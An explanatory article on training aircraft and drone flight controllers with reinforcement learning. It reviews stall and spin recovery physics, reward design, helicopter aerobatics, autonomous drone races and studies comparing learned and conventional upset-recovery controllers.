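# Can a machine learn to fly by trial and error? Training flight controllers on failures

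## What does it mean for a machine to learn to fly by trial and error?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and changes its behaviour to earn more reward. Engineers have applied it to flight since at least the 1990s. One use is to search for ways to recover an aeroplane from a stall, a spin or an extreme attitude, where pilots and ordinary autopilots sometimes fail. A program that practises often enough might find a recovery that no engineer wrote down. But the program will make mistakes as it practises, and a mistake in this kind of flying can destroy the aircraft.

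### How an aeroplane stays under control

A pilot steers a conventional aeroplane with four controls. The elevator, a hinged surface on the tail, pitches the nose up or down. The ailerons, near the wing tips, move in opposite directions to roll the aircraft. The rudder, on the fin, swings the nose left or right, and the throttle sets the thrust. *Deep Reinforcement Learning based Control Design for Aircraft Recovery from Loss-of-Control Scenario* (Sayyed, Konar and Sinha, 2026) describes the motion of an F-18 research aircraft with eight variables: airspeed, angle of attack, sideslip, bank angle, flight path angle (between the direction of travel and the horizontal) and three rates of rotation. The four controls cannot drive all eight independently.

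What matters most here is the angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. It can differ from the direction the nose points. An aeroplane that sinks with its nose level, for example, meets the air from below, at a large angle of attack. Up to a point, a larger angle gives more lift. Beyond a critical angle the wing stalls, which means the air no longer follows its upper surface, lift drops and drag rises. To recover, the pilot has to push the nose down, often towards the ground, and wait for the aeroplane to gain speed before pulling up, because pulling up too early stalls the wing again.

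Stalls also set a lower limit on speed. Cunis, Burlion and Condomines (2017), in *Non-linear Analysis and Control Proposal for In-flight Loss-of-control*, explain this through trim conditions, the combinations of speed, thrust and elevator position that hold an aeroplane in steady flight. Each speed above the stall speed has two trim conditions, one at a low angle of attack and one at a high angle. As the aeroplane slows, the two get closer until they merge at the stall speed, and below that speed there are none. The stall is therefore one boundary of the flight envelope, the range of speeds, attitudes and loads within which designers intend the aircraft to fly.

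The load on an aeroplane is measured by the load factor, which is lift divided by weight and which the pilot feels as g. It is 1 in straight and level flight, 2 in a level turn at 60 degrees of bank, and negative when the pilot is pushed up against the straps. Pulling out of a dive raises the load factor, and too high a load factor can break the wing or make the pilot black out. A higher load factor also raises the stall speed, by about 41 per cent at 2 g, so a hard pull can stall an aeroplane that seemed to be flying fast enough.

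If one wing stalls more deeply than the other, the aircraft can begin to rotate as it falls and enter a spin. A spin can sustain itself. Sayyed and colleagues describe it mathematically as a cycle that attracts the aircraft's motion and holds it. In a flat spin, the nose stays near the horizontal and the elevator loses most of its effect. To recover manually, pilots usually reduce power to idle, set the ailerons to neutral, apply rudder against the rotation, and push the elevator control forward.

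Pilots call these situations upsets, meaning unintended departures from normal flight. ICAO (2018), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, lists the criteria as the nose more than 25 degrees up or 10 degrees down, more than 45 degrees of bank, or an airspeed unsuitable for the conditions. Loss of control in flight is a broader term. In the *Airplane Flying Handbook* from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, it covers any significant deviation from the intended flight path, and it often results from an upset.

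### How many accidents begin this way

Loss of control caused 32 per cent of fatal accidents to commercial jets between 2005 and 2025, more than any other cause, according to Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026). Flying a controllable aircraft into terrain and running off the runway accounted for 18 per cent each. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) attributes only 6 of the 31 fatal accidents between 2016 and 2025 to loss of control, but those six killed 428 of the 1,115 people who died on board. That is about 71 deaths per accident, compared with about 27 in the others.

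The recent trend is good. Airbus counts no fatal loss-of-control accidents in the past decade among fly-by-wire jets, in which computers relay the pilot's commands to the control surfaces and can keep the aircraft within its flight envelope. Airbus builds most of these jets and has an interest in the comparison, but it draws on a large sample of 293 million flights since 1988. The airlines' trade association, IATA (2026), recorded no loss-of-control accidents in 2025, for only the second time. That count could change, because IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) places the crash of Air India flight 171, which killed 241 people on board, under "Other End State", a category that includes accidents whose investigations are unfinished. Boeing leaves the same crash out of its totals because its category is still undetermined.

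Loss of control is the leading cause of fatal accidents in US general aviation, roughly all civil flying outside the airlines, according to the FAA handbook. The overall fatal accident rate there has also fallen, to a preliminary 0.61 per 100,000 flight hours in fiscal 2025 (FAA, 2026). For a new airliner, then, the best protection is probably software that prevents an upset. A controller that recovers from one is more useful for light aircraft, older jets, military aircraft and drones, or for an airliner whose protection has failed.

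### One episode of stall recovery

Suppose a simulated aeroplane has just stalled at 3,000 feet. The learning program receives the state, a list of measurements such as airspeed, angle of attack and rotation rates. It picks an action, a position for each control surface. The simulator calculates how the aeroplane moves over the next fraction of a second and returns a new state and a reward. If the program pulls the nose up, the angle of attack grows, the aeroplane sinks faster and the rewards are poor. On another run from the same start, it happens to push the nose down, the wing begins to lift again and the rewards improve. Each run, called an episode, ends in recovery, in failure or at a time limit.

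The policy is the rule that turns a state into an action. In modern work it is usually a neural network, and learning means adjusting the network's numbers so that actions that led to high reward become more likely.

People write the reward, and much of what the program learns depends on how they write it. Sayyed and colleagues used a reward with two stages. While the aircraft is rotating faster than about 10 degrees per second, the program loses points for the rotation. Below that rate, it loses points mainly for being away from the desired angle of attack, and it gains bonuses for coming within one degree of its targets. If the aircraft leaves the flight envelope, the episode ends and the program loses 1,000 points.

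The program does not try to maximise the next reward alone. It maximises the discounted return, a weighted sum of all the rewards still to come:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + γ³r₄ + …

Here r₁ is the reward for the next action, r₂ the reward for the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. (Aeronautical engineers use the same letter for flight path angle; the two have nothing to do with each other.)

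Although Sayyed and colleagues set γ close to 1, at 0.99, their simulation advances in steps of a hundredth of a second, so a reward one second away counts for about 37 per cent of its value. At ten seconds the factor is about 0.00004, which shrinks the 1,000-point penalty for failure to roughly a twenty-fifth of a point. A failure that far ahead hardly affects the sum directly, so the program has to learn to avoid it from the smaller penalties along the way.

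If the program's first attempts favour pulling, it has to explore to learn what pushing forward does. Exploring means trying actions whose results are uncertain in order to learn from them. Sayyed and colleagues use proximal policy optimisation, in which the policy assigns probabilities to actions and draws one at random, with a bonus for keeping the choices varied. The method also limits how far any single update can change the policy. Some of the program's errors are therefore deliberate, and one made near a stall in a real aircraft could be fatal.

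### Whose errors are real?

The phrase "trial and error" covers three quite different arrangements, and most confusion about learning to fly comes from mixing them up.

Most commonly, the program practises in a simulator and engineers then freeze the policy, so that its parameters no longer change in service. Ng, Kim and colleagues (2003) took this approach in *Autonomous helicopter flight via Reinforcement Learning*. They fitted a mathematical model to a helicopter's dynamics, let the program learn inside the model, and then flew the helicopter with the resulting policy. Crashes during training are only simulated, but real errors can still occur later if the aircraft behaves differently from the simulator. A frozen policy cannot learn from those errors, so it will repeat them on the next flight unless somebody retrains it.

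A program can also practise on the real aircraft, so nobody has to trust a model of how a stalled wing behaves. But every error then happens in a real aircraft, including the deliberate ones. The amount of practice is also a problem. Sayyed and colleagues trained for 6,000 episodes of up to 200 seconds each, which is up to 333 hours of flying, much of it in or near a spin. No test programme would accept that with a crewed aeroplane, but one might with a cheap model aircraft at a safe height and a human ready to take over.

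In online learning, the policy keeps changing while the aircraft is in service. Its main appeal is that the controller could adapt if damage left the aircraft unlike any model of it. An early demonstration, *An application of adaptive learning to malfunction recovery*, simulated a much simplified two-dimensional aircraft with eight actuators, each pushing in a different direction. After the controller had learned to complete a navigation task, two actuators failed permanently, and it became proficient again. The mistakes it made while relearning were harmless in simulation, but in service they would happen on an aircraft already in trouble, perhaps with passengers aboard. Online learning also makes inspection harder, because the policy that inspectors test may change before the next day's flight, whereas a frozen policy would stay the same.

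| Arrangement | Errors during practice | Errors in service |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator practice, then a frozen policy | Simulated | Real, and the policy does not learn from them |
| Practice on the real aircraft | Real, on a test aircraft | Real; whether the policy learns from them depends on whether engineers freeze it |
| Online learning | Real, because practice and service are the same flight | Real, and the policy changes in response |

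### Why engineers want a controller that practises

Engineers usually design a flight controller around conditions they know. They approximate the aircraft's behaviour near a trim condition with linear equations and derive a controller that holds the aircraft there. They repeat this at other speeds and heights and switch or blend between the results, a practice called gain scheduling. Cunis and colleagues calculate a region around each trim condition from which the linear controller provably brings the aircraft back, and they propose treating the flight envelope as the union of those regions. An upset lies outside that union, where the control surfaces may have lost much of their effect and the aircraft may settle into a repeating motion such as a spin, which linear equations for steady flight do not describe.

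The kind of problem also differs. *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, by Sutton, Barto and Williams, divides control problems into two classes. In regulation and tracking, the controller follows a supplied reference path. In optimal control, it maximizes or minimizes some measure of the whole behaviour and needs no reference path. The paper places reinforcement learning among the methods for optimal control. Upset recovery fits this second class better, because the goal is known (level flight with height to spare) but nobody can say in advance which path leads there from an arbitrary tumbling start.

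Cunis and colleagues list several upset-recovery methods that don't use reinforcement learning, including controllers that switch between recovery stages and controllers that invert the aircraft's nonlinear equations. Learning is worth using only if it finds better recoveries than these methods or handles situations their designers left out.

The case for trying it goes back at least to Monaco, Ward and Barto's *Automated Aircraft Recovery via Reinforcement Learning* (1997). They wanted a system that would return a highly agile aircraft from a range of out-of-control states to straight and level flight as quickly as possible, without hitting the ground or injuring the pilot. They argued, in part, that limits like the last one can be hard to express in the forms that standard optimisation methods require.

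Their first experiments were much narrower than the aim. A simulated F-16 started at 5,000 feet with its nose as much as 45 degrees above or below the normal position, and the program could only push or pull the stick, choosing among five forces. It lost one point for every fiftieth of a second until the aircraft was level, so the fastest recovery earned the highest return. A conventional controller turned the stick commands into movements of the control surfaces. That controller could steady the aircraft by itself in mild cases, so Monaco and colleagues picked starting positions from which it would not have been enough.

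With five stick forces to choose from, the simulated aircraft hit the ground from the steepest dives even at full permitted stick, because the forces were too weak rather than because the policy was at fault. With nine forces, up to twice as strong, the program overshot level flight and oscillated around it indefinitely. Monaco and colleagues fixed this by increasing the number of inputs describing the situation from about 30 to about 180, and by training for 72 hours on a workstation that ran at roughly twice real time. They then tested the program with learning and exploration switched off. In the worst cases, recovery took 11 to 12 seconds and the aircraft lost about 1,670 feet, most of it while the program was already pulling as hard as it could. After further training, the program also learned to stay between -1.5 and 3.5 g, over a slightly smaller range of starting positions.

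All of this training was simulated and limited to pitch. The model's aerodynamics came from linear approximations, which represent the sudden loss of lift in a stall poorly if at all, so the program practised recovery from unusual attitudes more than recovery from stalls. Monaco and colleagues had begun to add roll, which requires the program to coordinate two stick movements, and reported promising early results but much longer training times. Sayyed and colleagues have since extended this kind of work to simulated flat spins. *An Aircraft Upset Recovery System with Reinforcement Learning* (Demir, Cilan and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot-activated recovery system for jet trainers.

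## Have machines learned aerobatic flight this way?

Monaco and colleagues produced their recoveries only in a simulator, but real aircraft have flown learned aerobatics since the mid-2000s. Most of these aircraft were small and unmanned (the X-62A, a modified F-16, is the main exception), and people supplied much of what the computers needed. Aerobatics is a useful test because it takes an aircraft through many of the attitudes of an upset, such as inverted or vertical flight, often while rotating fast. But an aerobatic pilot enters these attitudes on purpose, from steady flight, and knows what should happen next.

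### The Stanford helicopters

Pieter Abbeel, Adam Coates, Andrew Ng and colleagues did the best-known early work, teaching model helicopters to fly aerobatics. Stanford University dates its videos of the first flips and rolls to November 2006. The helicopters were competition models, about 1.4 metres long and weighing 5 to 6 kilograms. A computer on the ground calculated the commands and sent them through a hobby transmitter, but only while a human pilot held down a switch. If the pilot let go, control passed to the pilot's own sticks.

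Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, describe the loop they used. First a pilot flies the helicopter while the computer records its motion and the stick positions. The computer then fits a model to the record, a set of equations that predict how the helicopter will accelerate. The equation for roll, for example, has this form:

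change in roll rate = B × roll rate + C × stick position + D + noise

B describes how quickly a roll dies away, C describes how strongly the stick affects the roll, and D describes a constant tendency to roll one way. The computer calculates the values that best match the recorded flight.

Next, an optimiser looks for the controller that earns the most reward in a simulation built from these equations. It starts with a rough flight path, replaces the equations with linear approximations near that path, and solves the simplified problem. The solution gives a new path, and the optimiser repeats the process with that one. The team then tests the controller on the real helicopter. If it flies well, they stop. Otherwise they use the data from the test flight to improve the equations and run the optimiser again.

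This took very little flying. For flips and rolls, the pilot flew for five minutes, sweeping each control back and forth, and the first model was good enough. Funnels, which are fast sideways circles with the nose or tail pointing at the centre, took two rounds of the loop, and no manoeuvre needed more than three.

The pilot did not turn the helicopter upside down to collect the data for the flips, because the sensors were less accurate in that position. The model could still predict inverted flight because, in the model, the forces on the helicopter other than gravity do not depend on which way up it is. This approach would not work for an aeroplane near a stall, because data from normal flight do not show how a stalled wing behaves.

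The loop involves trial and error, but no deliberate exploration. The leading methods for collecting data at the time steered a machine towards states that its model predicted badly. Abbeel and colleagues rejected these methods because a controller that explores this way does not try to fly well and would invariably crash the helicopter. They flew only the controllers that were best according to their current model. These still made mistakes. The first flip controller, for instance, oscillated in the air, so they increased the penalty for sudden changes in the controls.

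In effect, the pilot did the exploring. That works if somebody can already fly something close to the manoeuvre, or if the physics of easier flying still applies. Neither is true for an airliner in a spin.

People also had to write the reward, which was a weighted sum of 24 terms. Abbeel and colleagues tried an algorithm that infers the weights from a pilot's flying, but the intermediate weights it produced were often unsafe to fly with, so they set the weights by hand. This took about an hour for the flips.

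### What the pilot's demonstrations added

In this early work, the team also wrote out by hand the path the helicopter should follow. This failed for the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum, because nobody could write down a path the helicopter could physically fly.

In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010), Abbeel, Coates and Ng derived the helicopter's target path from a pilot's demonstrations. The pilot flew each manoeuvre about ten times, and the team kept roughly the best five. Each demonstration was flawed in a different way. The algorithm treats them all as imperfect copies of one intended path, stretched or squeezed in time, and estimates the path that best fits them. With this method, the helicopter flew the tic-toc manoeuvre on its first attempt.

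The demonstrations also improved the model. The original equations could be wrong by as much as 3 g of vertical acceleration in some manoeuvres, mainly because they ignored the air that the rotor had already stirred up. Once the algorithm had lined up the attempts in time, the errors were similar at the same point in each one, so the team could learn a separate correction for each part of the manoeuvre. Adding data from the computer's own flights reduced the typical position error from 3.29 metres, on the first automatic flight of a complete airshow, to 1.75 metres. The pilot agreed that the computer flew the manoeuvres better than he had.

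The helicopter also flew "chaos", a manoeuvre that the pilot had not demonstrated and that many pilots consider the hardest of all. In chaos, a helicopter flips over and over in place while spinning around its own vertical axis at more than 300 degrees per second. The pilot demonstrated only the flips. Abbeel and colleagues then rewrote the equations so that the controller steered the tilt of the rotor and ignored where the nose was pointing, and they set the spin to a fixed 320 degrees per second. Human pilots already flew chaos, and the step from flips to chaos came from the engineers' mathematics rather than from the computer practising.

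Landing without engine power is the closest of these feats to an emergency recovery. If a helicopter's engine fails, the air flowing up through the rotor can keep it turning as the helicopter descends. Near the ground, the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to slow the descent, and gets only one chance. The Stanford controller glided forward at 8 metres per second while sinking at 5, began to slow down 9 metres above the ground, and levelled off at half a metre to land. For the slowing phase, it followed the path of the pilot's best attempt, but more slowly. The pilot preferred to arrive fast because he could judge height well. The computer could approach more gently because it was better at measuring rotor speed.

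The team made 25 of these landings, with the engine at idle and disconnected from the rotor, and none caused any damage. That is good evidence for a model helicopter but much weaker evidence for anything that carries people, because a controller that failed 11 per cent of the time would complete 25 landings in a row without a failure about once in twenty tries.

Collecting the data was also difficult. Engineers usually learn how an aircraft responds by making large control movements, but during an unpowered descent these slow the rotor and can make the helicopter impossible to control. Abbeel and colleagues used small, gentle movements and estimated most of the model from powered flight. Upsets and other emergencies often present the same problem, because data is most dangerous to collect in the states where it is most needed.

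### Quadrotors that practise in a simulator

Most recent work uses quadrotors, drones that steer by changing the speeds of four rotors. The controllers train in simulators, so they can explore in the way the Stanford team ruled out.

In *Reactive Aerobatic Flight via Reinforcement Learning*, Han, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a policy to fly a drone through a series of points, each with a required tilt. At some points the drone must be upside down. People chose the points and tilts, which set the outline of the manoeuvre, and the policy learned to fly between them. A hundred times a second, the policy receives the drone's state and the next two points, and sets the total thrust and the rates of rotation.

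Nearly all the reward comes from passing a point in the right place. A policy that has just started learning almost never does this, so it has little to learn from. Han and colleagues therefore begin episodes close to success. Their program starts with the drone at the point it should pass, already at the correct tilt, and calculates backwards with random control inputs to find states that could have led there. The first episodes begin from those states. As the policy improves, a second network estimates how much reward it will earn from a given state. The program uses these estimates to choose states of moderate difficulty, then works backwards again from those states. Some episodes begin from older states so that the policy still works from them, and others begin from the true starting positions.

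On three simulated courses, this method learned faster and ended with a higher reward than two alternatives that always began from the true starting positions. A similar method could help with upset recovery by starting training near level flight and working back towards the spin. But it relies on a simulator that can put an aircraft into any state at any moment, which nobody can do with a real aircraft.

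The policy trained with points that moved at up to 2 metres per second. In simulated tests, it succeeded in every flight when the points moved at 1 metre per second. At speeds above its training range, it still succeeded in most flights, with a success rate of 96 per cent at 2.2 metres per second and 78 per cent at 3.4.

Han and colleagues then put the policy on a real drone without further training. To prepare it, they had varied the simulated drag by up to 50 per cent and the drone's response to commands by up to 20 per cent, a technique called domain randomisation. The real drone flew through four gates in a row, partly upside down. It also stayed inverted while passing repeatedly through a gate moving at about 1 metre per second. It flew in a room where external cameras tracked the drone and the gates, so the policy had far better information than it would have outdoors. Han and colleagues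 describe these flights as successful but give no success rate.

In aerobatics it can also be hard to say what counts as flying well. Merk, Geles and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Acrobatic Flight from Preferences*, replaced the hand-written reward with a person's choices. The person watches two short clips of simulated flight and picks the better one. Five neural networks learn to predict a reward for each moment of a clip, and the method turns their predictions into a probability that the person will prefer clip A to clip B:

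P(A preferred to B) = Φ( (μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²) )

Here μ is the networks' average prediction of a clip's total reward, and σ measures how much their predictions disagree. Φ, the cumulative normal distribution, converts the result into a probability, which is one half when the two clips have the same predicted reward. Training adjusts the networks until these probabilities fit the person's choices. The policy then trains on the predicted reward plus an exploration bonus for states where the networks' predictions disagree.

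Merk and colleagues first tested the method on the powerloop, a vertical loop, using 1,000 artificial choices calculated from a hand-written reward. The policy reached 88.4 per cent of the score of a policy trained directly on that reward, compared with 55.2 per cent for an earlier preference method. These figures are averages over only three training runs, which varied widely, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

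They then collected 1,000 choices from a real person, which took 4 hours and 43 minutes including training. Leaving out ties, the person agreed with the hand-written reward only 60.7 per cent of the time, despite having written it, when guessing would give 50. In real flights, a 220-gram quadrotor performed continuous powerloops with policies from both kinds of training. It also flew a vertical figure of eight learned from human choices alone. Merk and colleagues, too, give no success rate for the real flights.

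The 60.7 per cent match suggests that a hand-written reward may not capture what its author wants. The problem is probably less severe for upset recovery, because a reward can directly include the lost height and the load on the wings. A person watching a clip would also be a poor judge of a recovery because, as Merk and colleagues point out, viewers see the shape of the path but not quantities such as rotation rates or energy.

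### Races against human pilots

Races are a tougher test than demonstrations because the organisers choose the course and failures are public. In 2019 a drone from MAVLab, a laboratory at Delft University of Technology, won the first professional racing season for autonomous drones, but Fortune (2019) reported that it fell far short of beating one of the best human pilots. Swift, a drone whose designers published their results in 2023, later beat champion pilots on an indoor track. In April 2025 a new MAVLab drone beat three human world champions at a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi.

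*MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the winning system. The drone weighed 966 grams and had one camera, with no outside help to find its position. A separately trained vision system located the gates and compared them with a map of the course to estimate where the drone was. A small neural network turned this estimate into motor commands 500 times a second. The network learned entirely in a simulator. In Live Science's *World's fastest AI-powered racing drone outflies the best human pilots*, team member Guido de Croon says it practiced "millions of tries".

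Each race was two laps through 11 gates, including a dive in which the drone reversed direction. MAVLab's drone reached about 100 kilometres per hour and set the fastest time of the event, 16.56 seconds. *Drift-Corrected Monocular VIO and Perception-Aware Planning for Autonomous Drone Racing* (2025), another team's account of the event, reports a top speed of 43.2 kilometres per hour in the time trial for a system with separate planning and control modules. The two systems differed in too many ways to credit the whole difference in speed to learning.

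In the knockout rounds, the drones' advantage was clearer in speed than in reliability. MAVLab's drone finished its quarter-final in 17.18 seconds and its semi-final in 16.59, and both human opponents failed to finish. The human it beat in the semi-final completed a later heat in 19.71 seconds. Neither the drone nor the human finished the final, although MAVLab took the title. Two other teams' drones failed to finish their quarter-finals.

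Bahnam and colleagues trained several policies that balanced speed and caution differently. The most reliable one took about 23 seconds to complete the course and succeeded in 88.4 per cent of 43 flights. They attribute most of its failures to development or hardware problems. The policy that won the time trial finished five of its seven flights. It crashed twice because hard manoeuvres pushed the accelerometer beyond its 16 g limit, so the drone could no longer estimate its own motion correctly. After the team corrected for this, the policy finished all three of its remaining flights.

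The simulator predicted lap times well but was poor at predicting crashes. Every policy succeeded in roughly 90 per cent of simulated runs, even when the team varied the drone's physical parameters by 30 per cent. But the simulator did not model the vision system's errors, which caused some of the real crashes. This is a problem for a safety case, because an engineer who wants to rely on a controller cares much more about its crash rate than its lap time.

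At the next championship, in January 2026, Minchan Kim, a human world champion, beat an autonomous drone from Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute (TII) by five races to four. TII's team set the best autonomous lap of the championship, 12.032 seconds, ahead of MAVLab's 12.832, according to ITWeb's *A2RL Drone Championship Sets the Pace for AI in Autonomous Flight* (2026). In the deciding race, however, the drone hit a gate and could not recover, DRONELIFE (2026) reported.

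A senior researcher from TII told Khaleej Times that the difference was that Kim could hit something and fly on, but TII's drone could not. She added that unfamiliar lighting could affect the camera, and that turbulence from a nearby drone could disturb the sensors until TII's drone lost control. In a separate race between four autonomous drones, two hit gates almost immediately, a third spiralled off course, and only one finished. MAVLab's drone also crashed in 2025, when it flew into another team's drone because it could not detect it.

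These contests tested whole systems, including cameras and software for estimating position, so they are imperfect evidence about learned controllers alone. Kim's advantage still matters because an upset begins with the kind of unplanned moment that follows a collision. The autonomous drone could fly an extreme course at the limit of its abilities, but it could not cope with that moment.

### Why a drone is a weak guide to an airliner

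Computers can learn to fly extreme manoeuvres, sometimes better than the people who taught them. None of these cases shows a computer inventing a manoeuvre nobody had asked for, because the Stanford pilot demonstrated the flips, Han and colleagues chose the tilts, and the racing organisers placed the gates.

The same is true of recent work on larger aircraft. Cilan, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *Perfecting Aircraft Maneuvers with Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to fly loops, barrel rolls and other manoeuvres in simulations of an F-16 and a Hurjet, a Turkish jet trainer. For each manoeuvre, either test pilots flew a reference version in a simulator or engineers drew up an ideal one, and the reward measured how closely the policy matched its angles and speed at each moment. A policy trained this way can become very precise, but the reward doesn't encourage it to find a different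 way to fly the manoeuvre.

A small drone also has much greater physical advantages for this kind of flying than an airliner. Merk and colleagues' quadrotor could produce thrust equal to 6.5 times its weight. An airliner's engines produce roughly 0.3 times its weight at take-off, so it cannot recover from a fall on thrust alone. A quadrotor gets its lift from its rotors and can hover, whereas a stalled airliner usually has to lose height to recover. MAVLab's controller could command a motor to go from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds, while a jet engine takes several seconds to reach full power from idle. The racing drone could also pull up to 7 g, while airliners typically have a design limit of about 2.5 g.

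MAVLab's drone crashed during the event, and the team repaired it, flew it round the course with one of their safer policies, and used the images from that flight to realign the camera. The crashes also exposed the accelerometer problem, which the simulator had missed. Crashing is a sensible way to find faults in a one-kilogram drone, but engineers would have to find and remove such faults from an airliner's controller before its first real emergency, without crashing airliners to do it.

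## Can practice produce recovery manoeuvres that nobody designed?

In the aerobatic work, people laid out the manoeuvre before the computer learned to fly it. Upset recovery leaves more room for invention, because engineers only have to specify the end point. But pilots and conventional controllers can already recover from many upsets without machine learning.

### What a learned recovery has to beat

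The pilot's spin drill (power idle, ailerons neutral, rudder opposite to the spin, elevator forward) needs no computer or model of the aircraft. *Learn to let go*, from the US Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), describes the timing. The pilot holds full opposite rudder until the rotation stops, moves the elevator control briskly forward to break the stall, and then pulls out of the dive. Most training aeroplanes stay in a spin only if the pilot holds them there, so letting go of the controls can work better than gripping them.

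Demir and colleagues describe a 1992 automatic recovery system that pilots of the F-117A, a US stealth aircraft, could trigger when in trouble. Its designers divided the possible situations into seven sectors, according to the aircraft's pitch and roll and how these were changing, and worked out a recovery manoeuvre for each. In 1999, before most of the work on reinforcement learning, another group searched for the recovery logic with a genetic algorithm, which generates many candidate controllers and repeatedly varies the best ones. Demir and colleagues say this method can find unintuitive recoveries, although the search was so slow that the group left out spins.

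The most useful benchmark is a NASA study by Crespo, Kenny and colleagues (2012), *Analysis of Control Strategies for Aircraft Flight Upset Recovery*. They simulated a scale model of a twin-engine airliner in seven upsets and tried five ways of recovering from each. The upsets were nose high, nose low, inverted, stalled, deeply stalled, spinning, and slipping sideways while rotating fast.

| Control strategy | Upsets recovered, out of 7 | Safety margin |
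|---|---|---|
| Control surfaces fixed at their cruise positions, automatic throttle | 3 | 42.1 |
| Feedback controller with fixed targets | 3 | 35.9 |
| The same controller with targets modelled on a pilot's actions | 7 | 75.8 |
| Aggressive controller with the same pilot-like targets | 7 | 51.5 |
| Moderately aggressive controller with the same pilot-like targets | 7 | 75.8 |

The researchers measured the safety margin by how far they could expand a box of starting states centred on level flight before some state inside it led the aircraft to break a limit, such as the maximum height loss or load factor.

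Leaving the control surfaces alone was enough for the nose-high, nose-low and stalled cases, because this aircraft tends to return to steady flight by itself. A feedback controller that aimed at fixed values of speed, angle of attack, sideslip and roll rate did no better, and it flew the inverted aircraft into the ground. Crespo and colleagues then kept the controller and changed only its targets, copying what a pilot had done in the simulator:

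target angle of attack = cruise value − k₁ × flight path angle

target roll rate = −k₃ × bank angle, when the bank exceeds 90 degrees

The first formula commands more lift when the aircraft is descending and less when it is climbing. The second rolls an upside-down aircraft upright. At smaller bank angles, the roll command counters any remaining yaw. With these few lines of arithmetic, the controller recovered from all seven upsets, although it lost slightly more height than the limit allowed when recovering from inverted flight. The aggressive controller followed commands more closely near steady flight, but it oscillated rapidly in the spin, which is partly why its margin was smaller.

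A policy trained to recover from a simple stall may do no better than the aircraft would with its controls held still. Inverted flight, deep stalls and spins are harder tests, but even there researchers should compare a learned policy with a short formula based on how a good pilot flies.

### A jet trainer that recovers upside down

Demir and colleagues, who work for Turkish Aerospace, published their study of the Hürjet trainer in April 2026. They gave the learned policy the same inputs and outputs as the conventional controller to make the comparison fair. The policy controls only the ailerons and elevator. Rudder and throttle were available, but the company's experts thought recovery should be possible without them. The policy therefore can't use the standard spin drill, which depends on the rudder.

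The program earns reward for bringing the bank angle and the flight path angle to zero. For each angle, the reward is

1 / (1 + error / scale)

which is 1 when the angle is right and falls to one half when the error equals the chosen scale. Flight path counts for three quarters of the total and bank for one quarter. The program also loses up to a tenth of a point each for moving the ailerons and the elevator quickly.

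The engineers needed several attempts to design this reward. Their first version contained only the two angles, and the policy made the controls oscillate. They added the penalties for fast movement, but found that if these were too large, the policy stopped moving the controls at all. Next they made the reward for one angle depend on progress with the other, so that the policy would deal with them in order. Training with that version never produced an acceptable policy.

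Demir and colleagues also noticed that their policies often pushed the pilot hard against the straps. They consider a load factor below −2 potentially lethal, so they ended any episode in which it fell that low. Ending an episode early punishes the program without subtracting points, because the program misses the reward it would have received at nearly every remaining moment. With their discount factor of 0.9, it can lose at most about 10 points this way, since 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … adds up to 10.

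With the new rule in place, the policy recovered from a steep climb by rolling the aircraft upside down, bringing the nose down to the horizon, and then rolling upright. Earlier policies had corrected the bank and the flight path at the same time.

Demir and colleagues report two test cases in detail. Times are approximate.

| Starting position | What had to recover | Conventional controller | Learned policy |
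|---|---|---|---|
| Climbing at 45 degrees, banked 100 degrees | Bank | 8 seconds | 6 seconds |
| | Flight path | Not fully recovered | 8 seconds |
| Climbing at 60 degrees, banked 30 degrees | Bank | 12 seconds | 8 seconds |
| | Flight path | Not fully recovered | 10 seconds |

In the 45-degree climb, the conventional controller exposed the pilot to negative g and the learned policy did not. In the 60-degree climb, the learned policy still produced some negative g. The starting bank angles may explain the difference. In the 45-degree climb the aircraft started banked at 100 degrees, so it had only 80 degrees left to roll before it was upside down. In the 60-degree climb it started at 30 degrees and had to roll through 150 with its nose still too high.

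The results are promising but hard to generalise from. The experts who preferred the learned policy worked for the company developing it. They judged it over the whole range of upsets, but Demir and colleagues give no success rate for that range. The conventional controller also looks like a weak baseline, because it did not quite reach level flight in either case. Neither case was a spin or a stall, so the study provides little evidence on whether two controls are enough to recover from those.

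### The physics of rolling inverted

Being inverted helps an aeroplane level off quickly from a steep climb. Its path must curve towards the ground, and gravity supplies only some of that curve, so the wings have to supply the rest. In an upright aeroplane, the wings would have to push it down, away from the pilot, who would rise against the straps, whereas in an inverted one they pull it towards the ground in their normal direction of lift and the pilot stays in the seat.

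For an upright aeroplane with its wings level, and leaving out the small contribution of thrust, the load factor is

n = cos γ + (V / g) × (rate of change of γ)

Here γ is the flight path angle, V is the speed and g is the acceleration due to gravity (9.81 m/s²). The sign of n reverses for an inverted aeroplane on the same path.

For example, suppose an aeroplane flies at a constant 150 metres per second while its climb angle falls steadily from 45 degrees to zero in 8 seconds. The angle falls at 0.098 radians per second, so the last term is −150 × 0.098 / 9.81, or −1.5. The cosine of 45 degrees is 0.7, so an upright pilot experiences about −0.8 g at the start of the manoeuvre and −0.5 g at the end, while an inverted pilot on the same path experiences about +0.8 g and +0.5 g.

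Gravity alone would bring this aeroplane level in about 11 seconds, as it would a thrown ball, and the pilot would be weightless throughout. The upright pilot experiences negative g only because the manoeuvre has to be faster than that.

The arithmetic also shows that the −2 g rule did not force the policy to roll inverted, since a pilot in this example could stay upright, push to exactly −2 g and level the flight path in about four seconds. But a slightly larger push would end the episode, which made hard pushing risky while the policy was still exploring. That risk may have been enough to steer it towards the inverted route.

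The order of the rewards may have helped too, but Demir and colleagues contradict themselves about whether they kept it. They describe a final version in which the reward for bank depends on the flight path, so that the program corrects the flight path first. But in their results, they say they abandoned this ordering because it brought no improvement. If the final version did keep it, the engineers supplied a good part of the manoeuvre themselves.

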